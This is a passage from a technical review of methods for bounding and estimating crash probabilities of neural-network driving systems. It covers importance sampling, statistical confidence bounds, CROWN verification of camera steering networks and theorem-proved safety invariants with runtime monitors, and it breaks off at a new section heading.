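Two tests in the appendix to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* are less extreme and show more clearly how loose the bounds are. In one, a failure occurs if the running total of ten random steps ever exceeds 11. All the Deep-PrAE estimates were valid upper bounds, at most 2.5 times too high. Their relative error fell below 5% with 30,000 samples in total, while that of plain simulation was still 15% after a million. Of the splits that the group tried, the tightest bound came from the one that used more than half of the samples, 17,500,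 for labelled runs.

The other test estimates the probability that the sum of six random quantities exceeds 140. Three of them have heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The solver accepts only linear and quadratic objectives, which suits normal variables, so the group converted each quantity into a normal one by matching percentiles. This conversion preserves monotonicity because larger values stay larger, but it requires the quantities to be independent. A hundred million plain simulations gave a probability of 1.23×10^-5. Deep-PrAE's estimate was 44% too high. Cross-entropy's was 66% too low, and the estimate from adaptive multilevel splitting, another standard rare-event method, was 48% too low.

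For testing a car, I would prefer the first of those errors to either of the others, and a regulator presumably would too. But a sum is monotone by construction.

 Traffic need not be.

### The car-following test

The driving experiment has one car following another for 60 seconds. Every four seconds, a normally distributed random number changes how hard the car in front accelerates or brakes, so a scenario consists of 15 numbers. The following car obeys the *intelligent driver model*, a formula from traffic research that sets its acceleration to

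A · [1 − (v/30)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where v is its speed in metres per second, s is the gap in metres and A is its maximum acceleration. The desired gap s* is 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, plus a term that grows when the car is closing in. The parameter γ sets the strength of the pedals: the car can neither accelerate nor brake at more than 2γ metres per second squared. At γ = 1 the brakes are very weak, and a typical crash happens when the car in front slows at a rate that the follower can't match.

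Lam gives the budget for this experiment as 10,000 samples. At γ = 1, the classifier's region had 42 dominating points and the lazy learner's had 5,644. The mixture has one bell curve for each dominating point. If all the curves have equal shares, the maximum weight is proportional to the number of curves, and the guaranteed limit on the variance is proportional to the square of that number. The lazy learner's limit is therefore about 18,000 times higher.

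Lam also reports that Deep-PrAE gave tighter bounds than the lazy learner in this test. If both use the same safe runs, this can't be true of the exact probabilities, because Deep-PrAE's region contains the lazy learner's. The difference must come from sampling error, which would be severe with 5,644 bell curves, or from a threshold that did not cover everything outside the hull. It is hard to tell which, because the true value is unknown. Lam notes that most of the methods he compared appeared precise, and that some of their estimates must have been too low.

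A hand-written formula controls the follower in this experiment, and the only neural network analysed is the classifier. The method could be applied to a learned driving policy without changes, because it treats the simulator as a black box. However, the monotonicity assumption would be harder to defend, because a trained network might brake properly at gaps of 30 and 28 metres but not at 29.

### When earlier braking prevents a crash

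Even for the formula, Arief and colleagues describe the failure set only as "close to" orthogonally monotone. The evidence in the appendix is a set of two-dimensional slices through five of the 15 dimensions, with the other numbers held fixed. In those slices, the crashes form monotone regions once the axes point the right way.

The assumption can fail in a simple case. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the follower keeps the model's basic gap of 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, which is 32 metres. The follower reacts at once but can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. The car in front may brake early, for up to four seconds, and later makes an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared.

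- **No early braking.** In the emergency, the car in front stops within 25 metres and the follower needs 100. The gap would have to be 75 metres, so they crash.
- **Early braking at 3.** The car in front slows to 8 metres per second. The follower takes two seconds longer to reach that speed and loses 12 metres of its gap, but it does not crash. Even if it then closes up to its normal gap of 14 metres, the emergency stop costs only 12 metres more. They don't crash.
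- **Early braking at 8.** This is the emergency stop at full speed again, and they crash.

Failures lie on both sides of a safe scenario along the same axis, so reversing the axis doesn't help. If the testers simulate only the middle case, the hull marks every milder case as safe, including the one with no early braking, and the classifier's region can then leave out a real crash. If steady driving followed by a sudden stop is the most common way to crash, the supposed upper bound could be well below μ.

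*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* has an extension for failure sets with "holes", which are pockets of safe scenarios that lie above failures. The program ignores any safe run that is harsher in every respect than some failed run, and the enclosure then holds with probability 1 − δ. But the extension doesn't apply to the braking case, because it requires each hole to be a minimum distance from the outer edge of the failure region, and the hole in this case begins right at the edge. If the later stop is at 2.95 metres per second squared, the cars barely crash without early braking, and early braking at 0.1 prevents the crash.

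Testers can at least check monotonicity against the runs they already have, because a failed run that is milder in every respect than a safe one disproves it. Finding no such pair proves little when there are many variables, because few pairs of scenarios are comparable. For two scenarios drawn uniformly from a box with 15 dimensions, the chance that a given one is milder in all 15 respects is 1 in 32,768.

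The same arithmetic limits how much a safe run can clear. If the runs are spread uniformly over the box, each clears 1/32,768 of it on average, so 10,000 safe runs would together clear less than a third. Concentrating the runs near the border of the failure region helps, but in the group's guarantee, the distance between the hull and the true border shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/d) for n runs and d variables. Halving that distance takes four times as many runs with two variables and about 33,000 times as many with 15.

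Arief assessed the method in much the same way in 2025. He told his audience that moving the threshold gives a loose enclosure in higher dimensions, that the enclosure may not be easy to guarantee, and that scaling up is a major challenge. He recommended the method where an upper bound on the failure rate is enough, but called it "not very useful" for anyone who needs the rate itself. The group has a separate method for that, Deep IS.

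## The case for sampling alone: point estimates and statistical confidence bounds

Teams that want the failure rate μ itself, and not just an upper bound on it, usually run the complete driving software in a simulator and record which drives fail. They estimate μ from these results without examining the network's weights.

### Testing the complete car

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI, shows why a tester might prefer to sample the whole system. It combines neural networks that interpret camera images with a conventional planner. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ran it on a simulated highway with five other vehicles and changing weather. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The perception networks correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner relied on a best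 guess that had shifted well forward, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Separate tests of perception and planning would have missed the problem, and separate proofs could have too, because neither part had failed badly on its own.

Norden and colleagues counted a drive as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. They estimated one failure in about 10,000 drives of ten seconds each, or one per 1,250 miles. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so real cars might avoid some of these failures. Because the method needs only one number from each drive, an outside tester can apply it without seeing a manufacturer's code.

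O'Kelly and colleagues had brought this kind of sampling to complete driving systems a year earlier. They argue against trying to prove a car safe, since no car can avoid every crash. Excluding crashes that aren't the car's fault wouldn't solve the problem, they say, because no set of rules can assign blame completely or objectively. They prefer to estimate the probability of a crash in ordinary traffic.

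This is a good argument against worst-case proofs, but not against certified bounds on μ, which also quantify the probability of failure. The practical objections still apply to these bounds: verification needs access to the system's internals, and the methods of 2018 could not handle state-of-the-art perception networks.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws scenarios not from p but from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, under which failures are common. Each scenario gets a weight, called the *likelihood ratio*:

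w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The estimate of μ is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs. A scenario that q makes a thousand times too common counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the two effects cancel on average:

E_q[w(X); X ∈ S] = ∫_S (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫_S p(x) dx = μ.

The cancellation only requires that q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose a scenario is a single number X with a standard normal distribution, and the car fails if X is at least 4. Then the failure probability μ is 3.2×10^-5, and plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs for a typical error of 10%. If we instead sample from q, a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, about half of the runs fail, the weights are exp(8 − 4x), and about 450 runs are enough for the same error.

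The ideal proposal q is p restricted to the failure set. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly μ, so one run would be enough to find μ, but constructing this q requires already knowing μ. Practical methods approximate this q in stages. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of scenarios, fits q to the most dangerous few per cent, and repeats.

Each of their scenarios consisted of about 500 numbers, 404 of which were weights in the network that drove the other cars. In scenarios drawn from the learned proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster. The proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as plain simulation. This gain is smaller than in the one-variable example, partly because the researchers limited how far q could move from p so that the importance weights would stay numerically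 stable.

Norden and colleagues mainly used *multilevel splitting*, which doesn't need a proposal. It first estimates how often a drive becomes mildly dangerous. It then makes small random changes to the mildly dangerous drives, estimates how often the changed drives become more dangerous, and repeats this at increasing levels of danger. Multiplying the probabilities from four stages, each one in ten, gives one in 10,000. Splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold, and an importance sampler trained on the failures that splitting found reduced it about a hundredfold. Practitioners consulted for the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that their companies already use similar techniques, and named scenario spaces with many dimensions as a key limitation.

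Long drives are difficult for the same reason. If new randomness enters at every step, the weight of a drive is a product of one ratio per step,

w = ∏ p(x_t | s_t)/q(x_t | s_t),

where s_t is the state and x_t the random disturbance. Products of many ratios vary enormously. Suppose each of the 55 steps in the cruise control problem has one standard normal disturbance, and q shifts every one of them by half a standard deviation. The weights still average 1, but their variance is over 900,000.

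In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the shift depend on the current state. In one test, a controller balances a pendulum, and the learned proposal pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. The samples then include falls on both sides, while a constant push would favour one. On four test systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than plain simulation and earlier importance samplers.

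### A number that can rank designs

Engineers often need to know which of two versions of a car is safer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), by the team that developed Deep IS, argues that upper bounds are of little use for this. Competing prototypes often perform almost equally well, so comparing their bounds is "far less meaningful" than comparing their true risks. If a bound may be 2 to 14 times too high, a car with a bound of 8 in a million could easily be safer than one with a bound of 4 in a million.

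Deep IS trains a classifier and finds dominating points as Deep-PrAE does, but doesn't enlarge the classifier's region to enclose every failure. It samples around the dominating points, runs the simulator on the sampled scenarios, and weights the actual failures.

The team compared the methods on two problems. In the first, a simple driving controller must respond to one car cutting in ahead while another follows closely behind. In the second, random noise may cause a traffic sign classifier to misclassify a sign.

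| | Plain simulation | Deep IS | Deep-PrAE | Deep-PrAE with repeated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: runs for a 20% error | 431,210 | 178,832 | 32,044 | 40,231 |
| Driving: result divided by reference value | 1 | 1.01 | 5.33 | 2.49 |
| Signs: runs for a 10% error | 18,181,798 | 418,983 | 118,370 | 199,372 |
| Signs: result divided by reference value | 1 | 1.02 | 14.26 | 9.54 |

Deep-PrAE needs the fewest runs partly because it estimates a larger number, so the same percentage error is a larger absolute error. Deep IS gives an estimate much closer to the reference value. Its saving on the driving problem is only a factor of 2.4, and the team concedes that this may not justify the effort of training the classifier and finding the dominating points. The saving grows as failures become rarer, reaching a factor of 659 in the sign test.

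### Underestimates that look precise

All these estimates depend on the proposal covering every important way to fail. Suppose the car in the one-variable example also fails if X is −3.6 or less. This second failure is five times as likely as the first and raises μ to 1.9×10^-4. The testers know only about the first failure, so they keep sampling around 4.

The proposal distribution produces a value of −3.6 or below about once in 68 trillion draws. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be near 3.2×10^-5, a sixth of the true value, with a reported standard error of about 2%. More runs shrink the reported error around the same wrong estimate.

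The estimator is still unbiased, because a bell curve around 4 can produce any value. About one test campaign in seven billion would include a draw from the other side. That draw would have a weight of at least five billion, which would push the estimated probability above 500,000. The average over many campaigns is correct only because it includes these rare, impossibly large estimates.

They also raise the true variance of a single run to about 1.6×10^14 times μ², compared with 5,200 times μ² for plain simulation. The testers would have done far better without importance sampling. The sample variance can't reveal this, because they calculate it from the same draws that missed the second failure.

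Arief and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the failures are X ≥ γ and X ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, the estimate from sampling around γ settles at the probability of the first failure alone. The measured error looks acceptable while the true relative error grows exponentially with γ. Adding a second bell curve around −3.6 would fix the example, but with a black box nobody knows how many bell curves are enough. They see the same danger in splitting, which can lose a whole group of failures when it has too few runs.

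Some published results may show the effect. O'Kelly and colleagues tested a camera-based driving policy with 50,000 runs each of importance sampling and plain simulation. Importance sampling gave the lower estimate at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, the estimates were 1.9 in 10,000 with importance sampling and 4.3 in 10,000 with plain simulation, about 2.5 standard errors apart. All four thresholds probably use the same runs, so a single chance deviation could explain all four differences. The researchers consider the importance sampling estimates better calibrated because their variance is lower, but missing a group of failures would also lower the measured variance.

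The sign-recognition test in Deep IS raises a similar question. Deep IS stopped searching after 72 hours and 100 dominating points, although the full number was much larger. The reference value is also uncertain, because plain simulation found one misread sign in 100,000 tries. At that rate a million tries would find only about ten, for a typical error of 30%. The Deep IS estimate agrees with the reference value to within 2%, but this doesn't rule out that the 100 points missed a sizeable share of the failures.

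*Mode collapse*, in which a search keeps finding the same kind of failure, also occurs with commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. More than 2,000 plain simulations produced no collisions. A sampler trained by reinforcement learning caused a collision in about 95% of 300 drives but was prone to mode collapse. A diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 drives, but these were more varied and more likely to occur under the assumed sensor errors.

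Warner and colleagues use the two samplers to find and diagnose failures, not to estimate a failure probability. An estimate based on the first sampler could have missed every failure outside the pattern it sampled most. They also ran the intelligent driver model, the formula that controlled the car in the main test of Deep-PrAE, and it crashed in 40% of plain simulations. Commercial software is a much harder test for sampling methods that work well on such simple drivers.

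### Exact bounds from plain runs

Unweighted runs can't hide a failure region in this way. If k of n independent runs fail, the exact binomial bound is the largest failure probability e at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least β:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) e^j (1 − e)^{n−j} ≥ β.

The bound holds with confidence 1 − β for any software and any number of failure modes. With k = 0 failures and β = 0.05, it reduces to the rule of three, so 2,000 drives of the truck without a failure give an upper bound of 0.15%. If 16 of 160,000 simulated drives fail, which is about the rate for OpenPilot, the bound is 1.5 in 10,000.

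More confidence costs relatively little. Going from 95% to 99.9% raises the bound after a clean record from 3.0/n to 6.9/n.

### Bounds from weighted runs

The binomial formula doesn't apply to importance sampling, because weighted failures don't count as one each. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* replaces it with a bound that allows for failures the proposal may have missed. The method first puts a ceiling on the weights by drawing a share α of the runs from a targeted distribution and the rest from p. This is called a *defensive mixture*. Since q is then at least (1 − α)p everywhere, no weight can exceed

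W = 1/(1 − α).

Let Z be the weighted result of a run, which is zero for a safe drive, and let Z̄ and V be the average and sample variance of N such results. An *empirical Bernstein inequality*, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, then gives

μ ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

with confidence 1 − β. The square root allows for the spread among the results. The last term allows for failures that no run has produced.

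Suppose the testers who know only about the failure at 4 draw half of their 10,000 runs from p. In almost half of such campaigns, they still see no failure on the other side, and their estimate is again near 3.2×10^-5. But their 95% upper bound is now about 0.0018, well above the true failure probability of 0.00019.

The last term raises the bound considerably, though. In the same example, 10,000 plain runs would typically include two failures, and the exact binomial bound would be 0.0006, a third as high.

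The method gave tighter bounds than plain sampling in the researchers' own tests. In a cruise control problem, they computed a set of starting states that would be safe if the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that brakes at only 3. The true failure probability was about 0.845%. The gap between the method's bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, compared with 1/√N for the binomial bound. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the method gave a bound of 1.38% from a million runs at 99.9999% confidence. The binomial bound was 1.43%, and the true value was about 1.37%.

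Failures are common in both tests. A million plain simulations of the drone would produce about 13,700. At 95% confidence, the last term of the new bound is always more than 8.6/N, while N plain simulations without a failure give a bound of 3/N. The new bound is therefore tighter only if plain simulation would produce roughly twenty failures or more. To certify a failure probability of one in a million, the inequality in this form needs more runs than plain simulation would need if none of its runs failed, however good the proposal is.

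### A guarantee from a learned safety margin

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, combine sampling with verification. They later developed the method into a tool called QuantiVA. For scenario parameters θ, such as speeds, distances and weather, let ρ(θ) be the smallest distance between the car and another road user during the drive. The method trains a small ReLU network f to predict ρ, then finds the largest prediction error λ over K random drives. If

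K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − η, the prediction error exceeds λ in at most a fraction ε of all drives.

A verifier then checks whether f(θ) − λ is at least the required distance for every θ. If it is, the car can fail only where the prediction error exceeds λ, so μ is at most ε. Such results are called *probably approximately correct*, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to η. The researchers set ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, for which the formula requires 1,582 drives. If the check passes, the car keeps the required distance in at least 99% of drives, with 99.9% confidence. The K drives must be independent of the ones used to train f, because otherwise the network may fit them unusually well, making λ too small.

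The extra steps add nothing if the only goal is to bound the failure probability. Whenever the verifier succeeds, all K drives must have been safe, because the predicted distance for each is at least the required distance plus λ, and the prediction is off by at most λ. By the exact binomial formula, 1,582 safe drives alone give an upper bound of 0.44% at the same confidence, and 688 are enough for a bound of 1%.

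The learned network also shows which combinations of parameters bring the car closest to a collision, and a large λ can reveal strange behaviour. In tests of LAV, a driving system that ranked third on a public leaderboard, the error was about 13 metres in a scenario with a pedestrian and 12 metres in one where another car runs a red light. The cause was a glitch that sometimes made the car stop in the middle of the road for no reason. It affected 1 of 3,000 runs in the pedestrian scenario and 26 of 3,000 in the red-light scenario.

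Li, Qin and colleagues removed these runs and retrained the network, which reduced the errors to 0.7 and 2.7 metres. Any guarantee computed afterwards covers only drives without the glitch. In the second scenario the glitch affected 0.9% of drives, almost the whole allowance of 1%.

### Conformal bounds

*Conformal* methods rely on a symmetry among drives from the same distribution. If we simulate 99 drives and record the smallest gap in each, a hundredth drive from that distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it has the smallest gap of all is 1 in 100. In general, the chance that the next drive is worse than all n previous ones is at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution.

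That figure is an average over lucky and unlucky sets of 99 drives. If all 99 drives were safe, the 95% confidence bound on μ is higher, at 3%, because it must also hold for most of the unlucky sets. A conformal guarantee of 1% is therefore weaker than a confidence bound of 1%.

Conformal methods are more often used to judge the situation a car is in. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies small cars that steer by camera. A program uses the latest images to predict the probability that the car will stay safe over the next frames. Conformal calibration then limits how far the predicted probabilities can be from the observed frequencies. For example, the car should stay safe in about 98% of the cases where the predicted probability is 98%.

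A car could slow down or hand over control based on such a prediction. The prediction isn't a bound on μ, because a car that fails often can have a perfectly calibrated predictor. Mao and colleagues also report that calibration worsens when the images drift from the training data, which can happen in long forecasts as small errors build up. They therefore adapt the program's safety evaluator to the new images.

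### What "99% confident" covers

Suppose a test report states with 99% confidence that μ is at most 0.1%. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues note in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) that statements of this kind contain two probabilities. The 0.1% describes the car, and the 99% describes the testing, which should produce a bound that is too low in at most one campaign out of a hundred. More runs can raise the confidence without making the car safer.

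The 99% confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unlucky sample. DNV, a company that certifies industrial systems, explains the empirical Bernstein method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It cautions that the result also depends on the simulator, the scenario distribution and whether the conditions of the statistical theorem hold. Each of these may be a larger risk than the 1% chance of an unlucky sample.

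Of these risks, a certified bound removes only that of an unrepresentative sample, but the computation it requires need not grow in proportion to 1/μ. On small systems, Badings and colleagues certified failure probabilities as low as one in a million within minutes. Sampling would need three million simulated drives without a failure to support the same bound at 95% confidence.

A proof also remains useful when traffic changes, because it doesn't depend on how common each scenario is. O'Kelly and colleagues, who otherwise favour sampling, acknowledge this advantage for verified components. A thousand drives without a failure don't guarantee that the car will handle a scenario that was too rare to appear in them but later becomes common.

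## First disagreement: whether the bounds stay tight enough on real driving networks

A certified bound stays valid when traffic changes, but it is useless if it is close to 1. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues considered verification infeasible for complete driving systems. In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher bounded the steering of four camera-based networks in a few minutes per test case, and they call verification a viable complement to simulation. Both views can be right, because bounds become loose for several separate reasons, most of which the steering study avoids.

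### Where the slack comes from

If a ReLU's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the gap between CROWN's upper line and the ReLU is largest at zero, where it equals u|l|/(u + |l|). The gap is 1/2 for a range of −1 to 1, and 1 for a range of −2 to 2. A wider range of inputs therefore loosens the bound at each neuron, and this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. Its output ranges from −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives a range of −42 to 24.3, which is 28% too wide, and interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32. The bounds are looser for larger networks. Ghalan and colleagues found that adding depth instead of width, with the same number of neurons, made their steering bounds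 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

Bounds on the car's state can loosen with each time step even if the bounds on the network's output are exact. Suppose a car repeatedly overshoots its target gap and falls back, so that its gap and relative speed, in suitable units, move around a circle. If each time step turns a square of starting states by 45 degrees, the square stays the same size, but the smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. If the verifier keeps only that box and repeats the process, the sides are 16 times their original length after eight steps, even though the true states are back where they started.

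Shen and Chou reduce this effect by keeping a linear formula for each state variable instead of a plain box, but slack still built up when they analysed a drone with a neural controller. Over their basic time horizon, the computed set had about 1.9 times the volume of a box around densely sampled flights. Over five times that horizon, the ratio was 18.6, excluding runs in which the computed set became infinite. Cutting the starting set into eight pieces lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite runs from 42% to 24%. Slack doesn't always grow this fast. For a learned model of the drone's motion that advances in discrete steps, the ratio rose only from 1.3 to 1.9.

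The bound gains more slack because it assumes the worst action and the worst state in every cell. In the earlier braking example, this made one bound 19 times too high. Smaller cells reduce this slack, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of 15 scenario variables into 10 intervals gives 10^15 cells, which would take a verifier about 32 years to check at a million cells a second.

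Cutting also helps less when there are many variables. Shen and Chou computed where the tip of a ten-joint robot arm could be after 100 time steps, a problem with 40 state variables. The computed range was 75% wider than the range found by sampling in one direction and 96% wider in the other. With 512 pieces, it was still 53% wider in the first direction and 44% wider in the second.

Sampling faces the same growth if it has to find every reachable state. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that locating a reachable set to within a distance r takes roughly

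(e^{LT}/r)^n

samples, where n is the number of state variables, T is the length of the run and L limits how quickly nearby states can separate. They also prove that in the worst case no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth. With 12 state variables, halving r multiplies the number of samples by 4,096. The theorem does not cover verifiers, which can clear a large box in one calculation. Nor does it apply to estimating a failure probability, because counting crashes doesn't require a map of the reachable states. The cost of plain simulation depends on μ and not on n, which is a real advantage for sampling.

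### Four steering networks in a simulator

Ghalan and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. A separate controller holds the car at 20 miles an hour, and a neural network turns the image from a front camera into a steering angle. For each road, they trained a large "teacher" network to imitate an expert controller, then trained two smaller networks to imitate the teacher. They trained the *clear-trained* network only on clear weather, and the *mixed-trained* network on fog, night and low sun as well.

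A verifier could let every pixel vary independently, but a range wide enough to include a night image would also include images that no camera can produce. The researchers instead rendered the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in the other condition, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The smallest networks take 7,056 numbers as input, but only s varies. The team had first tried a standard fog formula, which reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Blending has a weakness too, since an image halfway between day and night isn't necessarily what a camera would record at dusk.

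The next step is to decide how much steering error is too much. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) on each side. If a constant steering error Δδ lasts for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

With T = 1.85 seconds, the drift reaches the full 0.668 metres when the error is 0.84 degrees, or 1.2% of the network's maximum steering angle. The researchers chose T based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, then kept the same value for the arterial road. The proof therefore agrees with the highway driving partly because T was fitted to it. The agreement is not very sensitive to the fit, though, since the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of T in which the tolerance changes almost threefold.

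The verifier checks one view about every 14 metres. For each view, it divides the range of s into 16 sub-intervals and uses CROWN to bound how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. It takes the worst bound for each view and averages these over the lap. The network passes if this average stays within the tolerance in both directions. An earlier version tested only the worst view and rejected networks that drove well, because a brief steering error that soon reverses hardly moves the car.

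Sixteen pieces were enough to keep the bounds tight. With four, one bound exceeded the tolerance by 7%. Optimising the slopes of CROWN's linear bounds took far longer and made almost no improvement.

The strength s may differ from view to view. With 133 views on the arterial road and ten strengths at each, there would be 10^133 combinations to drive. The verifier needs only 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds per case, because the average has one term per view and the worst combination takes the worst strength at each. In a closed loop, the worst strength can't be found separately for each view, because the steering at one view changes what the camera sees at the next. The study avoids both the slack from repeated time steps and the exponential number of cells by replacing that feedback with a fixed set of views and the constant T.

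### The sixteen cases

The table shows whether the car kept its lane in three laps, its largest distance from the lane centre, and the verifier's verdict.

| Network (number of ReLUs) | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained (5,152) | Kept lane, 0.91 ft; certified | Kept lane, 1.32 ft; certified | Left lane; refused | Left lane; refused |
| Highway, mixed-trained (15,456) | Kept lane, 0.39 ft; certified | Kept lane, 0.37 ft; certified | Kept lane, 0.85 ft; certified | Kept lane, 0.54 ft; certified |
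| Arterial, clear-trained (50,944) | Kept lane, 1.37 ft; certified | Left lane; refused | Left lane; refused | Left lane; refused |
| Arterial, mixed-trained (101,888) | Kept lane, 1.30 ft; certified | Kept lane, 1.95 ft; refused | Kept lane, 1.00 ft; refused | Kept lane, 2.19 ft; certified |

The four verdicts for clear weather are vacuous because the verifier measures changes from the clear image, and in clear weather there are none. Of the other twelve verdicts, all six for the highway and four of the six for the arterial road match the driving results.

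In the two mismatches, the mixed-trained network drove safely in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. The researchers found sequences of strengths for which the network's own steering averages 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so no sound method could have certified it, however tight its bound. No constant strength pushes the average above the tolerance. The fog would have to thicken and thin from one view to the next in exactly the most harmful pattern, which CARLA cannot render. The bound is tight enough here, but the set of disturbances includes weather the car is unlikely ever to encounter.

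By contrast, the clear-trained network on the arterial road steers worse at some intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. Its average steering error is 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so a check of the full-strength images alone would have passed both cases. But the error peaks at 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. The verifier found these peaks because it covers every strength between zero and full.

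Ghalan and colleagues use the peaks to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. That explanation is doubtful because the car drove its laps only in full-strength fog and sun, not at intermediate strengths. If the error at full strength was within the tolerance, something else must have made the car leave its lane. The average may hide a large error in one bend, or the network may steer badly once the car has drifted and the camera sees a view outside the fixed set. The highway's low-sun failure is similar, since the steering goes outside the tolerance only when the strength varies. The verifier's refusals were correct in these three cases, but perhaps for the wrong reason.

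The certified low-sun case also calls for caution because the car used all 2.19 feet available to it, to two decimal places. The certificate bounds how much low sun can change the steering, but it doesn't cover the errors the network already makes in clear weather.

CROWN's bounds were therefore tight enough for these networks and this disturbance, which is described by a single number. The link from steering error to lane departure is weaker, and nobody has proved it.

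### From a steering bound to a probability

The study gives no failure probability because it assumes no distribution over the fog strength s. If s were constant during each drive, the 16 sub-intervals could serve as cells. The verifier would average the bounds over the lap for each sub-interval, then add up the probabilities of the sub-intervals whose average exceeds the tolerance. The sum would be an upper bound on the failure probability. If three sub-intervals exceeded the tolerance, every strength were equally likely, and 2% of drives took place in fog, fog would contribute 3/16 × 2%, or about 0.4%, to that bound.

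If the strength changes along the road, the calculation needs a joint distribution for all 133 strengths, including how similar neighbouring ones are. Such a distribution could give the strange fog patterns almost no probability, but dividing a 133-dimensional space into cells is infeasible. The calculation would have to describe the fog with fewer numbers, such as its average density and how quickly it varies. A complete bound would also need distributions for speed, position in the lane and type of road. Even then, it would cover only the probability of excessive steering error until someone proves how that error affects the car.

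### Proving one decision instead of a whole drive

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, avoid the slack that builds up over time by using an *invariant*, a set of states that the car can never leave as long as each decision meets a certain condition. Their car follows another in a single lane. A state belongs to the set if the cars do not overlap and

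x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B).

x_e and v_e are the position and speed of the rear car, x_o and v_o are those of the front car, and L is the length of a car. B is the front car's maximum braking, and b is the braking that the rear car can always achieve. The inequality means that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. If the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the front car at 20, with b and B both equal to 5 metres per second squared, the rear car needs 50 metres more than the front car to stop.

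A decision is safe if the rear car could still stop in time after holding its chosen acceleration until the next decision. Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car that always makes safe decisions never hits the car in front, however long the trip. All that remains is to check that the network makes a safe decision in every state of the set. No reachable set grows from step to step, because the proof covers one decision at a time.

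Two networks failed this test. The first had learned to brake, hold its speed or accelerate in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions containing unsafe decisions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

For the second network, the team made cars brake suddenly more often during training. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons, since the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with network size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind braking cars. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Drives that started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars.

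These thousands of crashes show that both refusals reflect real faults, not just loose bounds. The clean test drives are consistent with this because the unsafe regions may be rare. By the rule of three, 1,000 drives without a crash only show that the failure rate in that test is probably below 0.3%. Prebet and colleagues don't calculate how rare the regions are. In their model, a drive that starts in the safe set can crash only after an unsafe decision, so the probability of ever entering one of these regions would be an upper bound on μ.

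A network with 32 hidden neurons is tiny, but the same proof can protect a much larger one through a *runtime monitor*, which checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces an unsafe one with braking. When following braking cars, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor works the same way for a network of any size, but it needs the positions and speeds of both cars, which a camera-based system can only estimate.

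### Controllers that steer from images

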